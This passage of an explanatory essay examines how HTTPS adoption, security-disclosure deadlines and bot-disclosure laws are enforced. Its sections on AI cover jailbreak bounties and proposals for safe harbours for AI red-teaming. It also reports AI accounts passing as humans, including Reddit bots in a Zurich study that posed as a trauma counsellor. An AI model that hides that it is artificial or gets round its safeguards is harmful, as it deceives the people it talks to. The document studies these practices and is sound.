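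Google's view prevailed because it decided what Chrome would accept. Chrome rejected Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from that October, and Mozilla adopted a similar timetable. Symantec sold its certificate business to its competitor DigiCert before the first deadline. Among the long-standing sites that Aas and colleagues tracked, the number using Symantec or two of its other brands, GeoTrust and Thawte, fell from 17,215 to 561 during 2018, while the number using DigiCert rose from 7,419 to 20,811.

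In the rule of thumb, the public logs raised *q*, and the threat of removal made *F* as large as the issuer's whole business. Removing an issuer also hurts the websites that bought its certificates in good faith, so Google spread Symantec's removal over more than a year.

Browser makers can use the same power to raise technical standards when nobody has misbehaved. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting a widely used type of issuer key, ECDSA P-256, as part of a move towards encryption that quantum computers could not break. Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors to any site whose certificate depends on such a key, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Google published the plan on 3 December 2026, giving affected site owners just over three months to replace their certificates.

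### Whether sites had a choice

For sites still on HTTP in 2026, HTTPS is largely a rule that a few browser makers imposed rather than a voluntary convention. Site owners had no say in the labels or in which features browsers would withhold, and a business that depends on web visitors can hardly tell them to use another browser.

Browser pressure is a less convincing explanation for the sites that moved early. Most desktop browsing in Chrome and Firefox already used HTTPS by February 2017, when Chrome had been labelling unencrypted password pages "not secure" for only a few weeks. The owners of those early sites had responded to better features, cheaper certificates, public concern about surveillance or the slight preference Google's search ranking gave to HTTPS. Browser makers also had to keep their users, so they couldn't make warnings much more annoying than their rivals did. Free certificates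 helped adoption and also made the pressure fairer, because it would have been much harder to defend penalizing sites for not buying a $178 product from a handful of companies.

The browser makers had mixed motives. HTTPS protects both readers and Google's advertising business from internet providers that insert advertisements into pages or build profiles of their customers. Readers' interests and Google's happened to agree in this case, but site owners could not have ensured this.

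Certificate issuers had a formal say through the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body in which issuers and browser makers negotiate common rules. In 2019 most of the issuers that voted rejected a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from about 27 months to 13. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 13 months, and the issuers shortened their certificates' lifetimes.

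## Vulnerability disclosure and deadlines set by one side

Browser makers could press websites to adopt HTTPS because sites could not reach their visitors without a browser. A researcher who finds a security flaw in another company's software can press the company only with information it would prefer to keep quiet. For more than 25 years, that has been enough for researchers to set deadlines, after which they publish the details whether or not the software's maker (the vendor) has fixed the flaw.

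### Full, responsible and coordinated disclosure

A software flaw puts users at risk until the vendor releases a patch and they install it. A vendor that learns of a flaw privately can take its time, because its customers suffer most of the harm from an attack and don't know that the flaw exists. Publishing the flaw immediately puts pressure on the vendor and lets customers protect themselves, but attackers also learn of it before there is a patch.

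Supporters of full disclosure accept that risk and publish everything, with little or no warning to the vendor. Under responsible disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and normally keeps quiet until a patch is out. Many researchers disliked the name because it implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. In 2010 Microsoft began promoting a more neutral term, coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the vendor agree on the timing, sometimes with a third party's help. Many organisations now also use that term for policies with a fixed deadline, even though the vendor no longer has the final say on timing under such policies.

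Full disclosure thrived on Bugtraq, a mailing list that opened in 1993, partly because vendors often ignored private reports. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, which gave a vendor five working days to answer the first message. The researcher could publish if the vendor didn't answer, but would wait while it worked on a patch if it replied and stayed in touch.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, set a longer limit that year. From 9 October 2000, it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, even without a patch, barring special circumstances such as active attacks (CERT/CC, 2000). Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting 45 days "plays into the hands of the bad guys", who needed much less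 time. He also thought CERT/CC could hardly please both sides. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the limit at 45 days.

No standards body negotiated these deadlines. Two researchers submitted an Internet-Draft on responsible disclosure to the IETF in 2002, but withdrew it after participants objected that the subject was outside the IETF's technical work.

For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to make a reported flaw public, according to Project Zero (2019). Many patches took more than six months, and some flaws were never patched. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including rivals' products. Vendors had 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published the details.

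### One flaw from report to publication

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists the dates of each report. One flaw from 2026 was in PowerVR, a family of graphics processors designed by the British company Imagination. The table combines the listed dates with those that follow from Project Zero's rules.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Project Zero reports the flaw to Imagination |
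| About 6 March | 7 | Project Zero's rules call for a public notice that the report exists |
| 28 May | 90 | The deadline passes |
| 8 June | 101 | Imagination fixes the flaw |
| 11 June | 104 | Latest end of a 14-day extension |
| 27 June | 120 | Latest date for Project Zero to publish the details |

Project Zero grants the extension only if the vendor commits to releasing a patch within those 14 days. Otherwise it publishes on day 90. When a vendor fixes a flaw before the deadline, Project Zero waits 30 days after the fix so that users can install the patch. Imagination received reports of two other PowerVR flaws on the same day and fixed them on day 84, so the rules allowed Project Zero to publish those on day 114.

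The page lists the date when the first user's device received the PowerVR fix as "Unknown". Imagination licenses its designs to chipmakers, which supply phone makers, so a fix has to pass through several companies before it reaches a phone. Willis (2025) called the first part of this delay the "upstream patch gap". In July 2025 he announced early notices, in which Project Zero would name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of a report, but give no technical details. Companies further down the chain would then know to ask about a fix.

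Willis conceded that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no other companies downstream, but said such vendors were now a minority. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Schneier (2025) had "mixed feelings" about the change.

### Why the vendor's consent doesn't matter

The deadline is credible because the finder can publish without anyone's permission. Suppose that fixing a flaw within 90 days, instead of whenever it suits the vendor, costs $200,000 in diverted work (*c*) and earns $50,000 in goodwill (*b*). Customers would take $1 million of business elsewhere (*F*) if they learned that the vendor had left them exposed. Without a deadline, the chance that they find out (*q*) is perhaps 5 per cent. Under the rule of thumb *c* ≤ *b* + *qF*, the vendor then waits, because *b* + *qF* is only $100,000. With a credible deadline, *q*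 is close to 1, *b* + *qF* is about $1.05 million, and the vendor fixes the flaw.

Unlike a cartel's price war, which hurts the firms that wage it, publishing a flaw does the finder almost no harm and may improve the finder's reputation. It may harm the vendor's users instead. Project Zero argues that the added danger to them is small because it usually publishes only one of the several flaws an attacker would have to combine, and anyone skilled enough to complete the attack could probably find another way in. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. This reasoning is convenient for a team that wants to publish, but it is plausible as long as few flaws are still unfixed at the deadline.

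Project Zero has also enforced its deadlines strictly enough for vendors to believe its threat to publish. It granted extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of most computers, which Project Zero kept private for 216 days.

Google's rivals have little choice about receiving these reports. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero listed 44 unfixed flaws that were still within their deadlines, and it had reported 33 of them to Apple, whose phones compete with Google's. But the same deadlines apply to Google's own products. Of the six flaws that had passed their deadlines, five were in Google's Android software or Pixel phones and one was Samsung's. Vendors also get free expert testing, and their own researchers can impose deadlines on Google.

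Rivals often use the same components and so have the same flaws, which gives them another reason to tolerate disclosure deadlines. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that the time a vendor took to patch a shared flaw depended both on direct competitors with the same flaw and on affected firms in other markets. A vendor that delays may look bad beside a competitor that has already protected its customers.

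Vendors do complain about these deadlines. In January 2015, Microsoft objected publicly when Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled monthly patches. Google's Project Zero introduced a 14-day extension the following month, but kept the power to decide when to grant it.

### Whether disclosure speeds up patching

The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), in which Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information site. They estimated that publishing a vulnerability made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

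For example, if an unpublished flaw had a 1 per cent chance of getting a patch each day, it would take 69 days for half of such flaws to be patched. At 2.5 per cent a day, it would take about 27 days.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and that open-source vendors, whose code anyone can read, patched faster than others. But researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish. They may publish because a vendor is already slow, which would make publication look less effective than it is, or publish flaws that are easy to fix, which would make it look more effective. The blog The Shape of Code (2016) plotted the study's data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and questioned whether they support the popular belief that publication hurries vendors. The plot is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact multiplier, but it doesn't refute the finding,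 because it doesn't adjust for differences between the flaws, which the regression partly does.

Other kinds of pressure also seem to speed up patching. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure.

Project Zero's own figures suggest that vendors take its deadlines seriously. By 29 July 2025 it had dealt with 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and had published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5 per cent of cases. Of the 1,927 flaws counted since February 2015, when the extension became available, vendors fixed 1,629 (85 per cent) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero counts both groups as on time, which gives an on-time rate of 96.9 per cent.

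These figures have no control group, and Project Zero's earlier experience of six-month delays is only a rough comparison. The team also says that one unnamed vendor responded 40 per cent faster over seven years, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Some of the improvement may have come from delaying other researchers' reports, since Project Zero understands that some vendors handle its reports before those without a deadline.

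*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models how long a deadline should be when a public body sets it and the vendor decides when to release its patch. The vendor does not bear all of its customers' losses, so left alone it tends to patch later than would be best for society. A shorter deadline can correct this, but only if the vendor is able to work faster.

### Legal threats, safe harbours and bounties

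Vendors can weaken a deadline by making publication risky for researchers who find flaws. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened the research group SnoSoft with legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, then backed down. In August 2008 Boston's transit authority won a court order that stopped three MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare cards at a conference. Another judge lifted the order after the conference had ended.

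Many companies now offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes for other companies, offers standard wording called the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. Anthropic adopted it for a programme it has since merged into its bug bounty. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but that policy does not stop a company from suing.

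A bug bounty pays researchers for valid reports, which gives them a reason to report a flaw privately instead of selling it. But the terms may also restrict publication, and a researcher who accepts money in return for indefinite silence can no longer enforce a deadline. CERT/CC advises researchers to consider the legal effect of a non-disclosure agreement before they report anything. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a security company, gives vendors 120 days, allows no extensions, and rules out joining programmes that prohibit publication.

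Researchers also need to know whom to contact. Since 2022 an IETF specification has described security.txt, a small file that a company places at /.well-known/security.txt on its website:

```
Contact: mailto:security@example.com
Expires: 2027-06-30T23:59:00Z
```

Like robots.txt, security.txt is a plain text file that no one has to publish. But a company that publishes one gains from receiving vulnerability reports even if its rivals don't publish one, so this convention needs neither a penalty nor many adopters.

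### From convention to legal duty

Governments have turned some of the convention into law, starting with the least contentious parts. In 2020 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to publish disclosure policies and accept reports from outsiders.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, because it covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. From December 2027 manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy, provide a contact address and fix flaws without delay. Fines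 can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The law does not set a number of days for a patch or specify when researchers may publish, so it leaves out the part of the convention that gave researchers their power. The September duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and manufacturers report them to authorities, not to the public. While the EU was negotiating the law, dozens of security specialists warned that governments could use such reports for spying, or that the reports could leak. Volunteers who write non-commercial open-source software are mostly outside the law, so it does little about the largest backlog of 2026.

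### More flaws than maintainers can fix

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects with its models and publishes a running count of the results on a dashboard. The May figures below come from a message on Openwall's security mailing list (2026), and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

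| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, while the backlog tripled. Many of the reports were recent, so some of the backlog was still within its deadline. The 5,087 reports covered only part of the models' output, which Anthropic listed as 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those as real.

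Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that human checking limits how quickly the company can report flaws. The maintainers who receive the reports are often volunteers. According to an Anthropic passage quoted on the link blog skybrian, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

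Maintainers can fix a small number of reported flaws quickly. On Project Zero's 2026 list, the maintainers of FreeType, an open-source program for drawing fonts, took zero to four days to fix each of four flaws, and the Linux kernel's developers took 7 to 31 days to fix each of five. But a volunteer project that can fix two serious flaws a week and receives 40 at once would miss a 90-day deadline for about 15 of them and a 30-day deadline for about 32. The volunteers can reorder their work in response to the threat of publication, but they would still have the same amount of time.

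In November, the security company VulnCheck criticised the programme in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted 217 findings that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed, 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

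KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared these claims with Anthropic's dashboard and found the criticism only partly justified. The dashboard lists 629 patched flaws, almost three times VulnCheck's figure. Comparing the fixes with all 37,966 candidates is also misleading, since Anthropic had not yet reported most of those candidates to anyone. The ledger also excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. VulnCheck's point about duplicates and rejected reports is stronger. Anthropic counts a flaw as a true positive even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it, so the 94.2 per cent overstates how many of the reports are useful.

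Maintainers increasingly have to check the reports as well. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to them without an outside firm's review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Anthropic requires more from people who report flaws to it. Under its bug bounty terms, they must validate each flaw and supply a working demonstration, and Anthropic may close AI-written reports that prove false or merely theoretical.

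VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, to Anthropic, or about 0.5 per cent of the entries for 2026. That implies a total of roughly 90,000 by early November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. Anthropic's discoveries therefore account for little of the increase in CVE entries so far, though most of the flaws it has reported do not yet have a public entry.

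In November both Project Zero and Anthropic responded to AI by announcing shorter deadlines. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) argued that attackers can now find the same flaws sooner and can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting 30 days after a patch no longer protects anyone. Her team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and no longer had time to negotiate over extensions. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later.

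| Finder | Time to fix in 2026 | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | – |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2027, 30 days from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From January 2027, 30 days for the two most serious grades and 45 days for the rest |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | – |

The Project Zero dates come from Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026). Anthropic will also bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, down from 30, according to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026). Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard.

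Shorter deadlines are easier to justify for a company like Apple or Microsoft than for a volunteer project. Large vendors can hire people and use the same AI tools, and by May some were releasing many more patches than before. Palo Alto Networks had put out over five times its usual number in one release, according to Anthropic. To help smaller projects, Anthropic's policy is to try to agree on a manageable pace before sending large batches of reports, and to supply a possible patch where its tools produce one.

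Anthropic has not always enforced its own deadline. In June VulnCheck identified ten findings that were past the 90-day limit but still unpublished. IT之家 reports that Anthropic is giving maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that are already overdue, and will publish those that remain unfixed from 1 January 2027. The delay is understandable, because Project Zero's argument that publication does little harm relied on there being few unfixed flaws, and a capable model can now do much of the work left in exploiting a published flaw. If publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws would endanger too many people, maintainers may reasonably doubt that Anthropic will do it, and the deadline will no longer pressure them to fix the flaws.

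### Flaws in AI models

Researchers have proposed similar rules for flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) recommends a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system that passes each report to every affected company. The shared system is important because a jailbreak for one company's model often works on its competitors' models too. The paper also recommends safe harbours for researchers. An earlier proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and others, 2024), asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

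The second promise deals with a problem that many software researchers don't have. Someone who tests a program on their own computer can keep testing it after falling out with the vendor. But most people can reach a leading AI model only through an account with its developer, and the developer can close that account. The developer may also have no equivalent of a patch. It can retrain the model or filter its inputs, but a slightly different jailbreak may still work. If the researcher publishes the jailbreak, anyone may be able to copy it and use it at once.

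AI companies have mostly adopted the parts of the convention that leave them in control. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of forbidden request, and in 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated its biological safeguards. OpenAI required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Its June 2025 policy on flaws it finds in other companies' software deliberately set no fixed deadline for disclosure.

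Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process for AI developers to tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. This would suit flaws that several models share, but it would depend on companies being willing to give competitors useful research. It would also leave out the independent researchers whose freedom to publish made software vendors keep to a deadline.

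## Laws that require bots to say they are bots

Since 2019, several US states and the EU have made it a legal duty in some situations to disclose that a bot is a bot. When a bot passes for a human, often only its operator knows, and the operator may lose sales by admitting it. By contrast, a researcher who finds a security flaw can publish it without the vendor's agreement.

### What California's first bot law leaves out

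The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), which took effect on 1 July 2019, defines a bot as an automated online account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". The law prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, but only if the operator also intends to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. According to Steptoe's *No Bots About It*, the drafters were thinking partly of election interference, such as Twitter bots that posted fake news.

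Anyone who brings a case has to prove all of those elements. If a shop's bot writes under the name Emma and truthfully tells a customer that a pushchair is half price, the shop has misled the customer about whom they are talking to, but arguably not about the content of the message, so it may not have broken the law. The law doesn't cover a bot that spreads false health rumours unless the bot is used to promote a sale or influence an election. It also doesn't cover a bot that turns people against a bill in the legislature. Ordinary phone calls seem to be excluded too, because the law applies only to public-facing websites and apps.

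The law's text specifies no penalty or enforcer. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that the law gives individuals no right to sue, although regulators and private plaintiffs could try California's unfair competition law instead. The law also puts no duty on online platforms, which is a large omission because platforms can see when and how an account logs in and are much better placed than readers to recognise automation.

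AB 410, a bill to amend the law, passed the Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025), so the 2018 wording still applies.

### The newer state laws

Later laws mostly dropped the question of the operator's intent. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI whether or not a reasonable person would be misled, and repeat the reminder at least every three hours. Users injured by a breach can sue.

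The duties towards minors are about to lapse for six months. An amendment signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes them without giving an effective date, so under California's usual rule they end on 1 January 2027. The notices for children that replace them start on 1 July 2027, when operators will also have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human or conscious. Between those dates, only the general notice covers children.

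New York requires disclosure whether or not a user would be fooled. Under New York General Business Law's *Notifications* (2025), the operator of an AI companion must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the start of an interaction (though this opening notice need not be repeated more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

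Utah Code's *Required disclosures* (2025) requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it only if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous" request to know. People in regulated occupations must disclose it without being asked, but only in interactions the law defines as high-risk. Under Utah Code's *Safe harbor*, a business avoids enforcement for a missing disclosure if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout it.

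Maine's law is the broadest of the state laws on selling. Maine Revised Statutes' *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) covers any chatbot used in trade that may mislead a reasonable consumer, and treats a missing notice as an unfair trade practice. To win a civil penalty, however, the state's Attorney General must prove that the conduct was intentional, according to Maine Revised Statutes' *Injunction; procedures*. Buyers who lose money or property can also sue under Maine Revised Statutes' *Private remedies*.

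In January, California will add a customer service rule for businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). They may not present a service chatbot as a human. When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment. Only public prosecutors can enforce the rule.

| Law | When someone must disclose | Penalty | Applies from |
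|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | To avoid liability for a deceptive bot used for sales or votes | None stated | July 2019 |
| Utah | When a customer clearly asks, or at the start of high-risk regulated services | Up to $2,500 per violation in the 2024 text | May 2024, narrowed May 2025 |
| Maine | When a chatbot used in trade may mislead a reasonable consumer | Up to $10,000 per intentional violation | 2025 |
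| New York | At the start of AI companion use and every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day | November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | When a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | By the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2026 |
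| California AB 1609 | When a large firm's service chatbot is likely to mislead a reasonable person | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 for each repeat | January 2027 |

### The European duty

The EU postponed much of its AI Act in July 2026, but not the duty in Article 50 to tell people they are dealing with AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amending law moved the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date moved to August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Within Article 50, the law delayed only the requirement to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50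 of the AI Act*.

The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they describe in detail what the Commission expects. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, with reminders where people may grow attached to a chatbot or rely on it for financial or health advice. A system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. A sentence in the terms and conditions, calling the program an "assistant", or a general statement that a website uses AI is not enough.

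A provider can skip the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the European Commission reads this exception narrowly. The Commission applies it to a coding assistant sold only to professional developers and to a character in a single-player video game, but not to help-desk chatbots on public websites. A separate exception for police work can cover undercover AI agents.

Companies can avoid this duty more easily by having a human representative read and send replies that an AI drafted, because the customer is then not interacting directly with the AI. The Commission tries to limit this by requiring a proper review, and says the mere possibility of human intervention does not count. But an outsider would struggle to tell whether an employee had read a reply or only clicked "send".

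### What disclosure costs a seller

The best-known evidence comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), a field experiment in which a financial services company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. The researchers randomly assigned customers to human workers or a voice chatbot. Some of the customers called by the chatbot heard at the start that it was a chatbot, while others heard this later or not at all.

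When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as the company's proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchase rates by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers hung up sooner and rated the disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same program. Purchases fell less when disclosure came later in the call or the customer had used AI before.

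These were tightly scripted sales calls, so they are close to the worst case for disclosure, and they predate modern language models. But the bias also appears outside sales. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a human or a bot. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost that advantage once players knew they were facing a bot.

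In customer service, the effects of disclosing that a chatbot is a bot are more mixed. *Trust Me, I'm a Bot* (Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt, 2022) reports two experiments. Disclosure reduced customers' trust, and with it their willingness to stay, when the service mattered a great deal to them. When the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure made customers more likely to stay, presumably because they expected less of a machine.

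A much larger study suggests that people will knowingly accept an AI if it does the job well. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel studied about 70,000 job applicants and found that 78 per cent picked an AI interviewer over a human when given the choice. The experiment did not compare disclosed with hidden AI, and job applicants have more reason to stay on the line than people who answer a sales call.

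The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) states that "everybody hates" chatbots and that companies use them to save on staff. If that is even partly true, companies have a motive to let customers assume they have reached a person.

### When a fine is large enough

Suppose a sales bot that hides that it is a bot sells to a quarter of the people it talks to, at a profit of $125 per sale. The seller earns an average of $31.25 per conversation. If disclosure cuts sales by 80 per cent, as in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the seller earns $25 less per conversation.

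By the rule of thumb *c* ≤ *b* + *qF*, with no other benefit from disclosure, a fine of $2,500 per breach makes compliance worthwhile when

25 ≤ *q* × 2,500, or *q* ≥ 0.01.

At least one breach in a hundred must end in a fine. Utah Code (2024), the state's original law, sets the maximum fine at $2,500.

One per cent is harder to achieve than it sounds, because regulators investigate companies rather than individual conversations and then have to prove how many breaches there were. A seller that has 100,000 such conversations a year earns $2.5 million by hiding the bot.

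| Breaches the regulator can prove | Maximum fine | Chance of being caught needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.5 million | 100% |
| 10,000 | $25 million | 10% |
| 100,000 | $250 million | 1% |

Good records therefore matter about as much as a high fine. A company that keeps complete transcripts could face the penalty in the last row of the table, while one that deletes them may face only the penalty in the first row, unless deleting them is itself an offence.

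New York General Business Law's *Enforcement* instead sets a maximum fine of $15,000 a day, however many people use the service. An operator with a million conversations a day would need to gain only 1.5 cents from each to cover the fine. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order the operator to stop, which is probably the more serious threat to a large company. The EU's 3 per cent of turnover does grow with the company, and comes to €300 million for one with annual sales of €10 billion.

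Part of the $25 is business that goes to rivals who don't disclose their bots, so this is a temptation problem. If every seller had to disclose, customers who dislike bots could not switch to a seller whose bot pretended to be human, and honest sellers would lose less money. Sellers who would prefer to be honest have some reason to want the law enforced against everyone else.

### Why breaches are hard to find

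A customer who mistakes a bot for a person sees no reason to complain. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 paper *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, judges chatted for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time, then picked which one was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real human. Models have improved a great deal since then. The European Commission says the "obvious" exception should apply only where almost no doubt remains, partly because people and AI are becoming harder to tell apart.

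When bots are rare, most of the accounts that detection software flags can belong to humans. If a site has 10,000 accounts, 100 of them bots, a detector that catches 95 per cent of bots and wrongly flags 2 per cent of people would flag 95 bots and 198 people. About two thirds of the flagged accounts would be human. A regulator could not fine anyone on that evidence alone. Even after identifying a bot correctly, it would have to prove intent under SB 1001.

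Investigators do have one cheap way to check businesses that deal with the public, which is to pose as customers, ask whether they are talking to a human, and keep the answer. This suits Utah's rule well, since a business breaks it by answering a clear question falsely. Asking works less well as protection for ordinary customers, who have no reason to ask unless they already suspect they are talking to a bot.

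### Free speech and anonymity

A bot's posts can be the speech of the person who wrote or runs it, and people use bots for satire and art as well as fraud. In the United States, requiring a label therefore raises the question of when the government may compel speech. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, accept that a label neither censors a message nor names its author, but they worry more about enforcement. If the authorities suspect an account is a bot and its owner denies it, the owner may have to give up their anonymity to prove they are human. The false alarms in the example above show how many people this could affect.

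American courts strongly protect anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Commercial speech gets less protection, and in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) the Court allowed states to require factual statements that keep advertisements from misleading people. A rule that a shop must label its sales bot is therefore fairly safe from legal challenge. The part of SB 1001 about votes is more open to challenge, which helps explain why the law requires proof of deception. This narrow wording makes the law easier to defend in court, though it also makes it hard to use.

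In its guidance, the European Commission wants AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or negotiating a contract, to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. Disclosing whom an agent acts for is reasonable when it signs a contract, but harder to justify when someone uses it to ask a clinic or a union an awkward question that they could have asked by phone without giving a name.

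### Established firms and covert operators

In the rule of thumb, *c* is small and *q* is close to 1 for a bank or a phone company that puts a chatbot on its own website. Disclosure does the company little harm, because customers who came with a question have less reason to leave than people who answer a sales call. A breach is easy to see, because anyone can open the chat window and look for the label. The company also has a reputation to protect.

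The wording of the laws also gives such companies a reason to label every chatbot. Whether a "reasonable consumer" would be misled depends on each chatbot's design and users, and a company that labels everything doesn't have to judge each case. The law firm Verrill (2025) expected many businesses covered by Maine's law to disclose in all cases, and noted that some already did. Much of this labelling would probably happen without a law, but the laws set a minimum standard for how clear the label must be.

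A covert operator gains nothing from a label, because the scheme depends on people believing in the fake person. The operator may be abroad, use hundreds of accounts, and run a freely available model with no built-in notice. For this operator, *c* is the full value of the deception, and *q* is tiny.

For several months, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-written accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant personal experience, including a trauma counsellor. The researchers reported that no user said they suspected an AI had written the comments, and the forum's members learned of the experiment only when its moderators announced it in April 2025. SB 1001 would have been little help even if the accounts had targeted Californians, because the researchers were not selling anything or trying to influence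 an election.

Reddit's systems had caught and banned some of the accounts during the experiment. A platform can ban an account without identifying the operator, proving intent or going to court. SB 1001 leaves platforms free to do this but does not require it.

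## Which conditions separate the conventions that held

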